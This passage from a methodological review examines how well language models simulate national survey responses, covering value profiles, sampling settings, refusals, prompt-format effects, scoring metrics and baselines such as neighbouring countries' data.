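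The table shows how well the three strongest simulated emotions matched the three strongest human ones. The score is the number of emotions on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so one shared emotion gives 0.2 and two give 0.5. The figures are averages over several runs.

| Model | Germany, no profile | Germany, with profile | Mainland China, no profile | Mainland China, with profile |
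|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Only Gemini changed much, improving on Germany and getting worse on mainland China. Fear was one of the three strongest emotions among the mainland Chinese participants, but no model put it in its top three. Hong Kong has no score because its participants showed no clear pattern of emotions.

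This is weak evidence against national scores themselves. Ni and colleagues changed the scores, the personal details and the language together, so a helpful effect of one could have hidden a harmful effect of another. They also tested only one scenario and looked at facial expressions rather than attitudes. Still, Hofstede's formulas combine the average answers of a whole group, so it isn't clear what it means for one simulated person to have a power distance of 62, which is a good reason to doubt this kind of profile. Ni and colleagues also assumed the spread around the national score, whereas Abels and colleagues took theirs from real respondents.

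Some researchers turn the scores into words. To generate role-played conversations, *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) uses prompts that describe cultures with phrases such as "highly hierarchical" and "moderately collective", based on Hofstede's scores, and add each country's place on the Inglehart-Welzel map. In a survey simulation, such labels could remove real differences from the prompt, because two countries whose scores fall in the same band would get the same description.

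*LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025) gives the model a written cultural profile of each population, including small-scale societies that big surveys rarely reach. The simulated populations were tested in economic experiments, including one in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. The populations behaved differently from one another and bore a "qualitative" resemblance to real ones where human data existed. This is promising for places with no survey, but qualitative resemblance is a much looser standard than matching country means.

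*Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) used Hofstede's scores to adjust the traits of simulated people from six nations, then checked whether the differences between the simulated groups ran in the directions those scores imply. Up to 75% of them did. Because the scores shaped both the prompt and the expected result, this mostly shows how well a model follows a description. Models varied a lot even in this ability. The smaller of two Gemma 3 models separated the cultures strongly, while the larger one barely separated them.

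### Using survey data to predict survey data

Abels and colleagues avoid this circularity by testing on questions that aren't in the profile. But their method has a related weakness, because it needs real interviews from Ghana before it can simulate a Ghanaian, and those interviews already contain the answers to the 35 test questions. So the method can't substitute for a survey in a country that has never had one, and could only extend an existing survey to questions the interviewers didn't ask.

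Leaving questions out of the profile is a sensible way to imitate that situation, but eight of the 35 test questions are closely related to ones left in. The profile includes how important God is to a person, and four test questions cover the importance of religion, religious attendance, being religious and confidence in religious institutions. Views on abortion and homosexuality are a strong hint about views on divorce, having signed a petition is a strong hint about joining boycotts and demonstrations, and happiness is a strong hint about life satisfaction. Questions on confidence in the courts or support for rule by experts are a better test of what the model can infer.

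The profiles and the correct answers also come from the same interviews. If the Ghanaian sample included too many city dwellers, both would be skewed in the same direction and the test wouldn't detect the problem. A stricter test would take the profiles from one survey and the answers from another.

The comparison with country prompts is uneven because a country prompt contains one word about Ghana, while the value profiles contain many Ghanaians' answers to ten questions. Beating the country prompt shows that a model can use this extra information, but not that a language model is the best way to use it. Abels and colleagues compare their profiles only with other prompts, never with a statistical prediction from the same answers.

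A very simple one would use each country's position on the Inglehart-Welzel map:

predicted country mean = a + b₁ × (survival to self-expression) + b₂ × (traditional to secular)

To predict Ghana's confidence in the police, a researcher would estimate a, b₁ and b₂ from all the other countries in the WVS and then plug in Ghana's two coordinates. If this prediction were as accurate as the one the language model makes from a value profile, the model would add nothing for that question.

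The fair baseline for a language model depends on the gap the researcher wants to fill. The WVS didn't ask Iranians about casual sex, but it did ask people in many other countries, so a regression could estimate the Iranian answer, and a language model ought to beat that estimate. If nobody has asked a question anywhere, there are no answers to fit a regression to. Value profiles have their clearest advantage here, because a language model can still produce an answer.

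The closest study to such a comparison used American data. *Simulating Public Opinion* (Miranda and Balbi, 2025) took 25 facts about each respondent from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, and grouped them into demographics, political attitudes, and moral and social values. It used them to predict answers on ten topics, such as climate change and gun regulation. The main comparison was between Gemma 3 12B, which was given no answers on the topic in advance, and a random forest, a standard statistical method that was trained on two-thirds of the respondents and predicted the answers of the rest.

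Profiles with attitudes or moral values usually worked best for the language model. On climate change, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on individuals where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.59 with one fact from each group to 0.70 with all the attitudes and values. More information didn't always help. On gay marriage, the score fell from 0.68 to 0.66 at best. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) also found gains from value profiles in American polls, with one model's accuracy in the religion category rising from 44.5% to 57.4%.

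Given the same facts, the random forest usually predicted individuals' answers at least as well as the language model. On gun regulation, the forest led by 0.33 when both had only demographics, and by 0.08 when each used its best set of facts. The language model came closer to the overall distribution of answers on six of the ten topics, which Miranda and Balbi consider its main strength.

That advantage is less impressive than it sounds. The forest gave one predicted answer per person, and a method that always picks the most likely answer tends to overstate the popular ones. To estimate the overall distribution, a researcher could have copied the percentages from the two-thirds of respondents used to train the forest, which would have been almost exactly right because the split was random. The language model's achievement was to get reasonably close without seeing anyone's answer to the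 question.

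## Collecting answers and checking that the format does not decide them

Suppose a model is asked a yes/no question on whether religion is important. It would answer yes 51% of the time when playing someone from country A, 49% for country B, and 95% for country C. A researcher who records only the most likely answer gets a yes for A and a no for B, the largest difference possible, even though the two simulated countries hardly differ. The same method gives a yes for both A and C, which hides the large difference between them.

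A model's temperature setting controls how random its output is. Setting it to 0 roughly amounts to taking the model's most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each word in proportion to its probability, so repeated answers vary.

### One answer or many

*LLMs and Cultural Values* ran each prompt 12 times, ten at a temperature of 1 and two at 0. On average, 87% of a model's answers to a prompt matched its most common answer to that prompt. The average ranged from 76% for Llama 3.1 to 94% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

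Collecting too few answers makes countries look more different than they are in the simulation, because random errors also push them apart:

measured variance between countries = variance between the simulated countries + (variance between repeated answers / number of answers)

The number of answers averaged can have a large effect on the spread between simulated societies. Eriksson and colleagues divided this spread by the spread between real societies, so a ratio below 1 means compression. For GPT-5.4 in 26 societies, the ratio was 0.53 when they averaged five answers and about 0.64 when they averaged two. If the extra spread is all noise, the ratio would be about 0.44 with unlimited answers.

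A bug in the same study had a similar effect. At first, the team's program read only 15.6% of GPT-5's replies, fewer than one for each combination of society and scenario. On those replies, the ratio was 0.58 and the average correlation with the real differences was 0.21. With all the replies, the ratio fell to 0.49 and the correlation rose to 0.27. The missing data had made GPT-5 look better at reproducing the size of the differences and worse at reproducing their pattern.

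Reading the model's probability for every option avoids this noise. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) does this for 23 models on a five-point scale, then repeats the test with a differently built prompt. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn decided against it in *LLMs and Cultural Values* because earlier studies had found that a model's most likely first word often differs from the answer it goes on to write. For some models, this happened more than half the time. Models also split words differently in different languages, which makes the probabilities hard to compare.

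Researchers should use the same method for every condition they compare. Yao and colleagues collected up to 20 answers per questionnaire item at a temperature of 1 when the prompt named a culture, but one answer at a temperature of 0.2 for each demographic profile. If the spread of answers differs between the two conditions, these settings could be the reason.

### Counting refusals

Most studies drop refusals, which is safe only if the model refuses at random. Suppose a researcher asks a model 20 times how justifiable homosexuality is in some country, on a scale from 1 to 10. The model refuses five times, and the other 15 answers average 3. The country mean would be 2.5 if the missing answers were all 1 and 4.75 if they were all 10. Reporting both limits shows whether the refusals could change the order of two countries. If the model gives no answers for a country, researchers can't calculate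 a mean, which is why Tao and colleagues had no result for Libya from one model.

Replacing a missing answer with a middle value is worse. Nguyen and Ahmad did this, only as an illustration, when the Arabic model AceGPT-7B refused the question on national pride. The middle value placed the model nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe.

Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also make it harder to tell models apart. Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT sometimes refused the survey's wording, "How important is God". They measured noise as the variation between repeated answers plus the variation between 30 prompts, and divided it by the spread between models (not countries). For the typical model, the ratio was 1.45 with the new wording and 0.95 with the original.

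A refusal can contain a number. GPT-5, for example, sometimes declined to speak for a particular society and gave a general estimate instead. Eriksson and colleagues were right to exclude these estimates, which were not specific to any society and would have made the simulated societies look more alike.

### Reversing the options

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) is the best-known test of format effects. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, mostly at temperature 0 with three runs averaged. Newer models have since replaced all five.

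The researchers took 180 questions from Durmus and colleagues' collection, each with four ordered options and human data for 15 countries. They listed the options both from most to least and from least to most, and asked for the answer either as a number or as the option's full text. None of these prompts named a country.

On a scale from 0 to 1, where each step between options is 0.33, the standard deviation between countries in the human data was 0.114. Reversing the order of the options or changing the reply format often moved a model's average answer by more than that. A model's average would shift by about 0.114 if it moved one option in the same direction on about a third of the questions. Reversing the order renumbers the options ("very important" is 1 in one version and 4 in the other), so the test can't separate a preference for the first option from a preference for low numbers.

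People's answers depend on such details too, as *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) points out, but a shift larger than the typical difference between countries is alarming. How much it matters for cross-cultural tests depends on whether the format affects some countries more than others, which Khan and colleagues didn't measure. If reversing the options lowers the answers for every simulated country by 0.15, the differences between countries stay the same. Uneven shifts could easily happen near the end of a scale. If a model already gives Jordan the highest possible score on religion, a format that pushes answers up will raise only Sweden's score and shrink the gap.

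Eriksson and colleagues varied the format of prompts that named societies, using four newer models. They replaced the survey's six-point scale with one from 0 to 100, and separately asked the models how appropriate a behaviour was instead of asking them to predict people's ratings. The ratio of simulated to real spread stayed between 0.39 and 0.55 in all 12 combinations of model and prompt. The scale therefore doesn't explain why the simulated spread was smaller than the real one, although the direct question narrowed the gap a little in every model.

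Studies disagree about how fixed answer options affect models' responses. *GYROval* (2026) cites three studies. In the first, models' choices looked nearly random after corrections for the order and labels of the options. In the second, cultural effects grew stronger once models could answer freely. The third found models fairly consistent either way.

### Reasoning before answering

Khan and colleagues also looked for preferences that models don't state outright. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. Asking for two or three sentences of reasoning before the rating had a large effect on some dimensions (0.77 on long-term orientation and 0.49 on indulgence) but almost none on power distance (0.02). Whether the scale had four, five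 or six points mattered much less, with no effect above 0.09, though this was measured slightly differently.

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) measures how closely four models' ordering of countries matches the human order, where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation. The score was 0.05 with a plain prompt and −0.08 when the models reasoned first. It rose to 0.32 when the prompt also included contrasting examples from different countries, though GPT-4o didn't improve. Without those examples, reasoning evidently gave the models more opportunity to reach a wrong order.

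Researchers can't always turn off a model's reasoning. Eriksson's team planned to run the three newest models it tested without reasoning, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned on every call even at the lowest setting available. Researchers comparing models therefore need to report which ones reasoned.

### A neutral option

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality, using questions that forced the model to choose whom to save. Khan and colleagues later asked GPT-4o to compare every pair of 11 countries on a four-point scale and also found unequal values. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it every time, and the differences between countries disappeared.

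Neither format is clearly more accurate. A forced choice may turn a negligible leaning into a ranking, while "no preference" may be a safe reply that hides a real leaning. When the aim is to reproduce a survey, a simple solution is to offer a middle option only if the human respondents had one.

### Grouping countries by one or two dimensions

Khan and colleagues next asked whether a match on a few cultural dimensions predicts a match on the rest. They divided 65 countries among the five models and had each model answer Hofstede's questions as a person from each of its 13 countries. They then used a program to group countries with similar scores, repeated the grouping with fewer dimensions, and compared the results using a measure where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means identical groups.

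With only one or two of the six dimensions, the groups scored close to chance. With most of the six, they scored above 0.8, partly because the larger sets share most of their data with the full set.

The human scores showed much the same pattern, so this isn't a failing of the models. Real countries that are alike in individualism may be quite different in indulgence. A good match on one dimension is therefore weak evidence that a model represents a culture. The simulated groups are harder to interpret, because when two countries were assigned to different models, the difference between them could come entirely from the models.

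### How far the models lay from people

The most quoted result comes from a third test, in which the models answered the 180 questions for each of the 15 countries. Khan and colleagues treated each set of answers as a point and measured the distances between points. With a prompt adapted from earlier work, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the human answers from different countries were from one another. With a prompt that a program had optimised using human answers to half the questions, the ratio was 1.94. They concluded that people in other countries are better stand-ins for a population than a model prompted to imitate it.

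This comparison is unfair to the models. Each human point consists of averages over many people, which remove individual disagreement. Each model gave single answers, which can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1 on a four-point scale. Running the same prompt three times at temperature 0 does little to change that.

A real person would also do badly on this test. On the divorce question, the standard deviation within both Pakistan and Sweden is 2.3 points, or about 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the 15 country averages have a standard deviation of 0.114 on a typical question, two of them are usually about √2 × 0.114 = 0.16 apart. A randomly chosen citizen would then be 0.26 / 0.16 = 1.6 times as far from their own country's average as that average is from another country's. If we include the person's distance to the other countries' averages, the ratio is about 1.9.

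This calculation is rough because it uses the spread from one question, but it suggests that a real respondent would score about 1.94. That score therefore isn't evidence that the answers were "un-humanlike", as the paper calls them.

The 6.14 is too large to explain this way. It is also inconsistent with the other published figure, because 6.14 × 0.16 is 0.98, which would be an error of nearly the whole length of the scale on question after question. Errors that large can't happen when most country averages lie well inside the scale. The paper doesn't explain the mismatch, so I would read 6.14 as a sign of a very poor match and not rely on the number itself.

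Part of the result still holds. The models gave single answers with both prompts, so averaging can't explain why the ratio fell from 6.14 to 1.94. The optimised prompt had the advantage of including real answers as examples, but the first prompt probably also did some harm. It told the model to "convince" readers that a typical person from the country had chosen the answer, which comes close to asking it to exaggerate. Anyone who can get only one answer per question from a model would still estimate a country's averages better by using another country's survey results.

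The models Khan and colleagues tested might still have been able to estimate the averages if asked. Daryani and colleagues had some success with newer models by asking for percentages. A fair repeat of Khan and colleagues' test would also ask for percentages, or compare the models' individual answers with those of individual respondents.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they ran a limited set of experiments and that models may be stable in particular cases. They write that their work "should not be understood as showing that [survey-based tests] are fundamentally invalid". They recommend that researchers pre-register such tests by publishing their plan before collecting answers, so that they can't choose the most convenient format afterwards. They also suggest deliberately trying to overturn a result by changing the method.

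Eriksson's team followed the first recommendation. After finding the compression in GPT-5's answers, the team registered the prediction and the rule for judging it before querying the other three models.

### Placebo cues

Even if the format stays fixed, adding a phrase to the prompt may change the answers regardless of what the phrase means. *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a drug trial, in which patients may improve after taking any pill. Drug trials use a placebo to control for this effect, but most studies of cultural prompting have no equivalent.

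The study tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and small versions of Llama 3 and Mistral. Each prompt described a person by one of nine kinds of cue. Country, name, food and words for relatives are related to culture, disease and hobby are only slightly related, and house number, favourite planet and favourite programming language are unrelated. The study used 30 cues of each kind, five wordings and 50 questions from each of four sets. Answers should vary with culture in the sets on regional etiquette and culture-dependent inference, but not in those on science and everyday ethics.

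If a model handled the cues correctly, its answers would change most when cultural cues were paired with cultural questions. Only GPT-4 came close to this pattern, and the other three models' answers varied about as much with placebo cues as with cultural ones. Llama changed seven of its 50 science answers when the person came from India and 14 when the cue was biryani. When asked whether picking a neighbour's prized roses is acceptable, it answered no for a learner of the programming language Java but yes for a learner of Groovy, and the reason it gave for the yes was that the sentence was grammatical.

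The study measured how much the answers varied, not whether they moved in the right direction, so some of the variation with country names may have been correct. In the published version, Mukherjee and colleagues question cultural prompting only for models whose answers change with arbitrary cues, a narrower conclusion than in their preprint. In a later paper, *To Generate or Discriminate?*, Pandey, Saha and Choudhury warn that sensitivity to the prompt and to settings such as temperature can make it hard to tell a biased model from a badly designed task.

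Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment on current models, but there is some related evidence. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) gave GPT-4o and Claude irrelevant details during rating tasks. These sometimes changed the ratings more than demographic details did, though less systematically. *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs* (2026) added cultural details to medical questions whose answers shouldn't depend on them. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by about five or six percentage points, while that of MedGemma-27B, a medical model, barely changed for most groups.

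Eriksson and colleagues discovered that their main prompt was accidentally missing a space between two words. When they restored it for 26 societies, the average correlation with the real differences changed by no more than 0.02 in any of the four models. This result is more reassuring, but a missing space disturbs a prompt much less than a fictional house number does, and individual answers could have changed without affecting the average.

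### A check with twenty versions

A small design can show whether the format decides a particular result. Researchers ask every question in 20 versions, combining two orders of the options, two answer formats (number and text) and five wordings, and use all 20 for every country. With ten countries and 30 questions, that is 6,000 prompts, or 30,000 answers if each prompt is run five times.

The table shows invented results for one question about how important religion is, scored from 0 to 1. Each row averages the five wordings to keep the table short.

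| Options listed | Reply | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | Number | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Most important first | Text | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Least important first | Number | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Least important first | Text | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Average | | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.22 |

Reversing the options lowers the average answer by 0.11, about as much as the standard deviation between countries in Khan and colleagues' human data. But A is 0.56 to 0.62 above C in every row, so the format doesn't decide that difference. A and B change places twice, and a researcher who used only the first row would have reported a gap of 0.10 between them, when the average gap over all the versions is 0.02.

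With more countries, it helps to separate the level shifts from the changes that affect countries differently. For each country and version, calculate what is left over:

leftover = answer − country's average − version's average + overall average

For country A in the first row, the leftover is 0.90 − 0.81 − 0.67 + 0.61 = 0.03. In this example the standard deviation is 0.34 between the country averages, 0.06 between the version averages and 0.04 among the leftovers. The 0.06 matters for getting each country's average right. For differences between countries, the relevant comparison is 0.34 with 0.04. The leftovers also contain sampling noise, which the repeats make it possible to estimate and subtract.

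A pair's order can be unreliable even when the overall ratio is good, as A and B show. Counting how many of the 20 versions put each pair in the same order helps identify such pairs. A researcher might decide in advance to report an order only if at least 18 versions agree on it. This is a rule of thumb, not a significance test, because the 20 versions share wordings and aren't a random sample of all possible prompts.

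Alongside the wrong-label control, a few placebo prompts with a house number in place of the country show how much the answers change when the extra words carry no cultural information. The plan should also set the temperature, the number of repeats and the treatment of refusals before data collection begins.

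## Scoring the differences between countries

For each country and question, researchers compare the mean of the model's simulated answers with the mean of the human answers. They score the agreement in several ways, and a simulation can do well on one score and badly on another.

### Five invented countries

The table gives invented human means for one question on a scale from 1 to 10, and four sets of estimates of them. The default answers come from a language model whose prompt names no country, and the prompted answers come from the same model when the prompt names one. The last two rows don't use a language model. In the first of these, every country gets the average of the five human means. In the second, each country gets a neighbour's human mean, so A and B swap values, D and E swap values, and C takes D's.

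| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean error | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human means | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | | | |
| Default answers | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3.0 | none | 0 |
| Prompted answers | 5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 8 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| International mean | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.0 | none | 0 |
| Neighbour's mean | 3 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 1.2 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The mean absolute error is the average gap between the estimate and the human mean, regardless of direction. Naming the country halves it from 3.0 to 1.5, but answering 5 for every country would reduce it to 2.0. A model could therefore achieve two-thirds of the improvement without distinguishing between countries. Directional alignment, the score in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, has the same weakness because it also measures only how much the distance falls.

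The correlation across countries for one question shows whether countries with higher human means also have higher simulated ones. It is a perfect 1 for the prompted answers because they all lie on a straight line:

simulated mean = 4 + 0.5 × human mean

Adding a constant to every answer, or multiplying every answer by the same positive number, doesn't change a correlation. The correlation therefore can't show that the simulation puts A and E only 3 points apart when they should be 6 apart. It is also undefined if a model gives every country the same answer.

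The slope of simulated on human means does show the problem. It is the number of points by which the simulated mean rises, on average, when the human mean rises by one. A slope of 0.5 means the model reproduces half of each difference. The slope says nothing about level shifts, though, and it mixes two faults:

slope = correlation × (standard deviation of simulated means / standard deviation of human means)

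A slope of 0.5 could also come from simulated countries that are as far apart as the real ones but whose positions correlate with the real ones at only 0.5, so it's better to report the ratio of the standard deviations as well.

The prompted answers are exactly right for E and 3 points too high for A. The same formula produced all five answers, and the relative positions of the countries are exactly right, so the larger error for A doesn't show that the model has worse information about A. A researcher comparing the errors country by country would probably conclude that it does. If a model's default answers are Western and naming a country moves them only part of the way toward that country's real answers, its errors will be smallest for Western countries even if it has equally good information about the others.

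A correlation across five countries has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Across 30 countries, 0.36 is enough, but neighbouring countries resemble each other, so the 30 provide less evidence than 30 independent countries would.

### Splitting the squared error

In *Comparing Simulated and Measured Values Using Mean Squared Deviation and its Components*, Kobayashi and Salam (2000) objected to judging simulations by correlation and regression. These tend to pick out the cases with low correlations, which aren't always the cases with large errors. They instead split the mean squared error into three parts that add up to the total. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Correlation Plateau*, prove the same formula for any kind of prediction. For country means, it is:

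mean squared error = (simulated average − human average)² + (simulated SD − human SD)² + 2 × simulated SD × human SD × (1 − correlation)

SD is the standard deviation across countries. The three parts measure errors in level, spread and order. In the example, the human means have an average of 5 and an SD of 2.28, and the prompted answers have an average of 6.5 and an SD of 1.14. The level error contributes (6.5 − 5)² = 2.25, the spread error contributes (2.28 − 1.14)² = 1.30, and the order contributes nothing because the correlation is 1. The total is 3.55.

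| | Level shift | Wrong spread | Wrong order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default answers | 9.00 | 5.20 | 0 | 14.20 |
| Prompted answers | 2.25 | 1.30 | 0 | 3.55 |
| International mean | 0 | 5.20 | 0 | 5.20 |
| Neighbour's mean | 0.16 | 0.02 | 1.42 | 1.60 |

"Wrong order" is a slightly loose name, because uneven spacing can lower a correlation even when the order is right. The zeros for the default answers and the international mean are also misleading, because neither puts the countries in any order. They score 0 only because the last part of the formula is multiplied by the simulated SD, which is 0. The parts add up only if the SD is calculated by dividing by the number of countries, whereas many statistics programs divide by one less.

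The split shows which errors a simple correction could remove. A researcher with human data for two of the five countries could work out the line, invert it (human mean = 2 × simulated mean − 8) and recover all five human means exactly. Without any human data, the researcher couldn't work out the 2 and the 8. No correction of this kind would fix the neighbours' order.

The error can fall without any improvement in the countries' order. Yan and colleagues studied neural networks trained to make numerical predictions, and found that the squared error often kept falling after the correlation had stopped rising, because the networks were still correcting the average and the spread. An automatic prompt search that minimises the distance to human answers could likewise keep reducing the error without improving the correlation.

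Squared error can even be lower when a model understates the differences between countries. For a given correlation, it is smallest when the simulated SD equals the human SD multiplied by that correlation. A model with a correlation of 0.5 therefore scores best when its simulated countries differ half as much as the real ones. Understating the differences is sensible when the aim is to estimate each country's mean, but it misleads anyone who wants to know how far apart the countries are.

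### Correlating across questions for one country

Some studies take one country at a time and correlate its simulated and human means across questions. This is much easier than predicting the differences between countries, because a model can do well by reproducing patterns that most countries share, such as rating family above leisure.

Suppose people in one country rate the importance of family 9.5, their satisfaction with life 7.5 and the justifiability of bribery 1.5, while people in another rate them 9, 6 and 2.5. If a model answers 9, 7 and 2 for both countries, its answers have a correlation of at least 0.98 with each country's ratings, although it hasn't distinguished between the two.

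Psychologists have the same problem when they measure how alike two partners are. *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being* points out that two people's profiles can be highly correlated just because both resemble the average. The remedy is to subtract each question's average first. In the invented example, the model's answers would then be the same for both countries on every question, leaving no differences to correlate with the human ones.

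### Baselines and controls

The simplest baseline predicts the international mean for every country. Its mean squared error equals the variance of the human means, as *Kling-Gupta linear regression* (2026) shows for any set of numbers, so a simulation in the example needs an error below 5.20 to beat it. Strictly, the average should leave out the country it is estimating, which raises the mean error in the example from 2.0 to 2.5. Leaving out a country with a high mean lowers the average of the rest, so these estimates have a correlation of exactly −1 with the human means. Researchers should therefore judge this baseline only by its error.

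A neighbouring country's data are usually a harder baseline to beat. In the example, using them gives a smaller error than prompting the model and almost the right spread, although it puts some countries in the wrong order. The comparison is fair if the researcher could get the neighbour's data. The same principle applies to individuals, and *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) examines whether simulated people add anything to a prediction from demographics.

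The wrong-label control tests whether the country name in the prompt affects the model's answers. If the prompt also contains a profile, the answers are worth scoring twice, once against the respondents' real country and once against the country named in the prompt.

### A test on 30 European countries

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Chuyao Wang, London School of Economics, September 2026) uses both a neighbour baseline and a wrong-label control. Its human benchmark is Round 11 of the European Social Survey, with 30 countries and 42 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration, health, religion and happiness.

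Wang drew 685 respondents from each country and turned 20 facts about each person, including country, age, education, income and political leaning, into a short biography in English. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, then answered all 42 questions for every respondent. Wang used one prompt to have the model answer as the person and another to have it predict the person's answer. The main test required 3.5 million answers, and the variations brought the total to 34.6 million.

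Wang mostly analyses the answers Qwen gave in the role of the person, which ranked countries better than Llama's. For the typical question, the simulated and human country means correlated at 0.44. The correlation was about 0.8 for trust in the police, parliament and the legal system, but negative for 11 of the 42 questions, including −0.82 for whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish.

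A model that had no information about European attitudes would be unlikely to get them so consistently backwards. The survey codes strong agreement with this statement as 1 and strong disagreement as 5, but the prompt said only "Scale: 1-5". A model that used high numbers for more tolerant countries would therefore give the wrong answer. Ten of the 11 reversed questions had scales that ran backwards like this. When Wang described the ends of the scale in words for 22 of the questions, the median correlation rose from about 0.32 to 0.65.

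Other correlations hide this fault. Pooling all countries and questions gives a high correlation of 0.82, largely because questions on a 0-to-10 scale get higher numbers than those on a 1-to-4 scale in every country. The correlations across questions within single countries are also high, from 0.69 in Bulgaria to 0.91 in Finland.

### Too close together and too high

The simulated country means were also much too close together. For the typical question, their standard deviation was only 0.28 times that of the human means. Sampling noise can widen the human spread and make a model look more compressed than it is, but there was little noise here, since the means from two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.98. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, which allows for this noise, the four models still produced only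 47% to 54% of the real spread.

Averaged over the questions, Wang's simulated means were also too high in all 30 countries, by between 0.36 points in Finland and 1.40 in Bulgaria. On some questions, a higher number means less agreement. Subtracting a constant from each question's simulated means would have removed 54% to 64% of the error, depending on how the questions are averaged. So more than half of the error came from shifts common to all countries and was unrelated to the differences between them.

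Wang also reports Lin's concordance coefficient, which equals the correlation if the level and spread are right and is closer to zero if they aren't. The prompted answers in the invented example have a concordance of 0.59, even though their correlation is 1. For the typical question in Wang's test, the concordance was only 0.04. A low concordance is a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether the correlation, the level or the spread is at fault.

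### The wrong country and the extra details

The model got almost all its information about the order of countries from their names. With only a respondent's age, birth year and gender, the median correlation was −0.03. Adding the country raised it to 0.52, and the country's name alone did just as well.

For the wrong-label control, Wang labeled each respondent's biography with a different country. The table shows the median correlation with the respondents' real countries for the 29 questions whose scales didn't run backwards.

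| Country in the biography | Correlation with the real countries |
|---|---|
| Right name | 0.56 |
| No name | 0.40 |
| Wrong name | 0.34 |

The model did worse with the wrong country name than with no name, so it was responding to the particular country and not just to the presence of a country name. The evidence for this difference is thin, however. When the two conditions are compared question by question, the median fall is 0.096 (95% interval 0.003 to 0.142).

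When a biography named the wrong country, the answers matched the named country about as well as the real one. If only the name had mattered, they should have matched the named country much better, so the rest of the biography must still have contained clues to the real country. A simple text classifier could identify the country from a biography that didn't name it 29% of the time, compared with 3% by guessing.

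The full biography of respondents had a median correlation of 0.44, lower than the 0.52 for the country's name alone. Adding education, main activity and household income to a short biography lowered the correlation by roughly 0.1, and household income seemed to cause most of the drop. In the full biography, these details lowered the correlation by no more than the typical difference between two identical runs.

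One possible reason is that the biographies described each respondent's income by its position within their own country. Someone in the sixth tenth of incomes in Bulgaria is much poorer than someone in the sixth tenth in Norway, but the model received the same sentence about both. When respondents' income positions differ between countries, this mostly reflects who took part in the survey and reported their income, so these differences may have added noise to the ranking.

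The full biography increased the spread between countries from 0.22 of the human spread with a short biography to 0.28, but the order of the countries became less accurate. A researcher who looked only at compression would have counted the full biography as progress.

### Neighbours did better

Predicting a country's answers by averaging the other countries in its region gave a median correlation of 0.55, about as good as the model's 0.52 with only the country's name. The regional average was much better than the model at predicting the level of the answers. Its error on the typical question was 5.6% of the length of the scale, compared with 18% for the model with full biographies, and it was closer on 41 of the 42 questions. Adding national income per person to the regional average raised its correlation to 0.62 and lowered its error to 5.2%.

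The ranking comparison could turn out differently if every question described the ends of its scale. The correlation of 0.65 was measured with such descriptions on only 22 questions, so it isn't comparable with the neighbours' 0.55. Still, a researcher who already has the neighbours' survey data has little reason to use either of these models to estimate a missing country mean.

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, similarly found that language models reproduced some broad patterns in life satisfaction across 64 countries but were less accurate than traditional statistical models. The language models' errors were largest in underrepresented places.

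Wang's two models are small and old by current standards. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) tested newer commercial models on attitudes to artificial intelligence in the 27 European Union countries. The study used the 2024 Eurobarometer, a survey run for the European Commission, and gave the models detailed descriptions of real respondents, including their country. The table shows two of the study's three attitude indices, which run from 1 to 4. The shift is the average simulated answer minus the average human one.

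| Model | General views, shift | General views, correlation across countries | Uses at work, shift | Uses at work, correlation across countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.70 | −0.26 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.02 | 0.48 | −0.27 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.01 | 0.73 | −0.33 | 0.60 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.18 | 0.58 | −0.69 | 0.19 |

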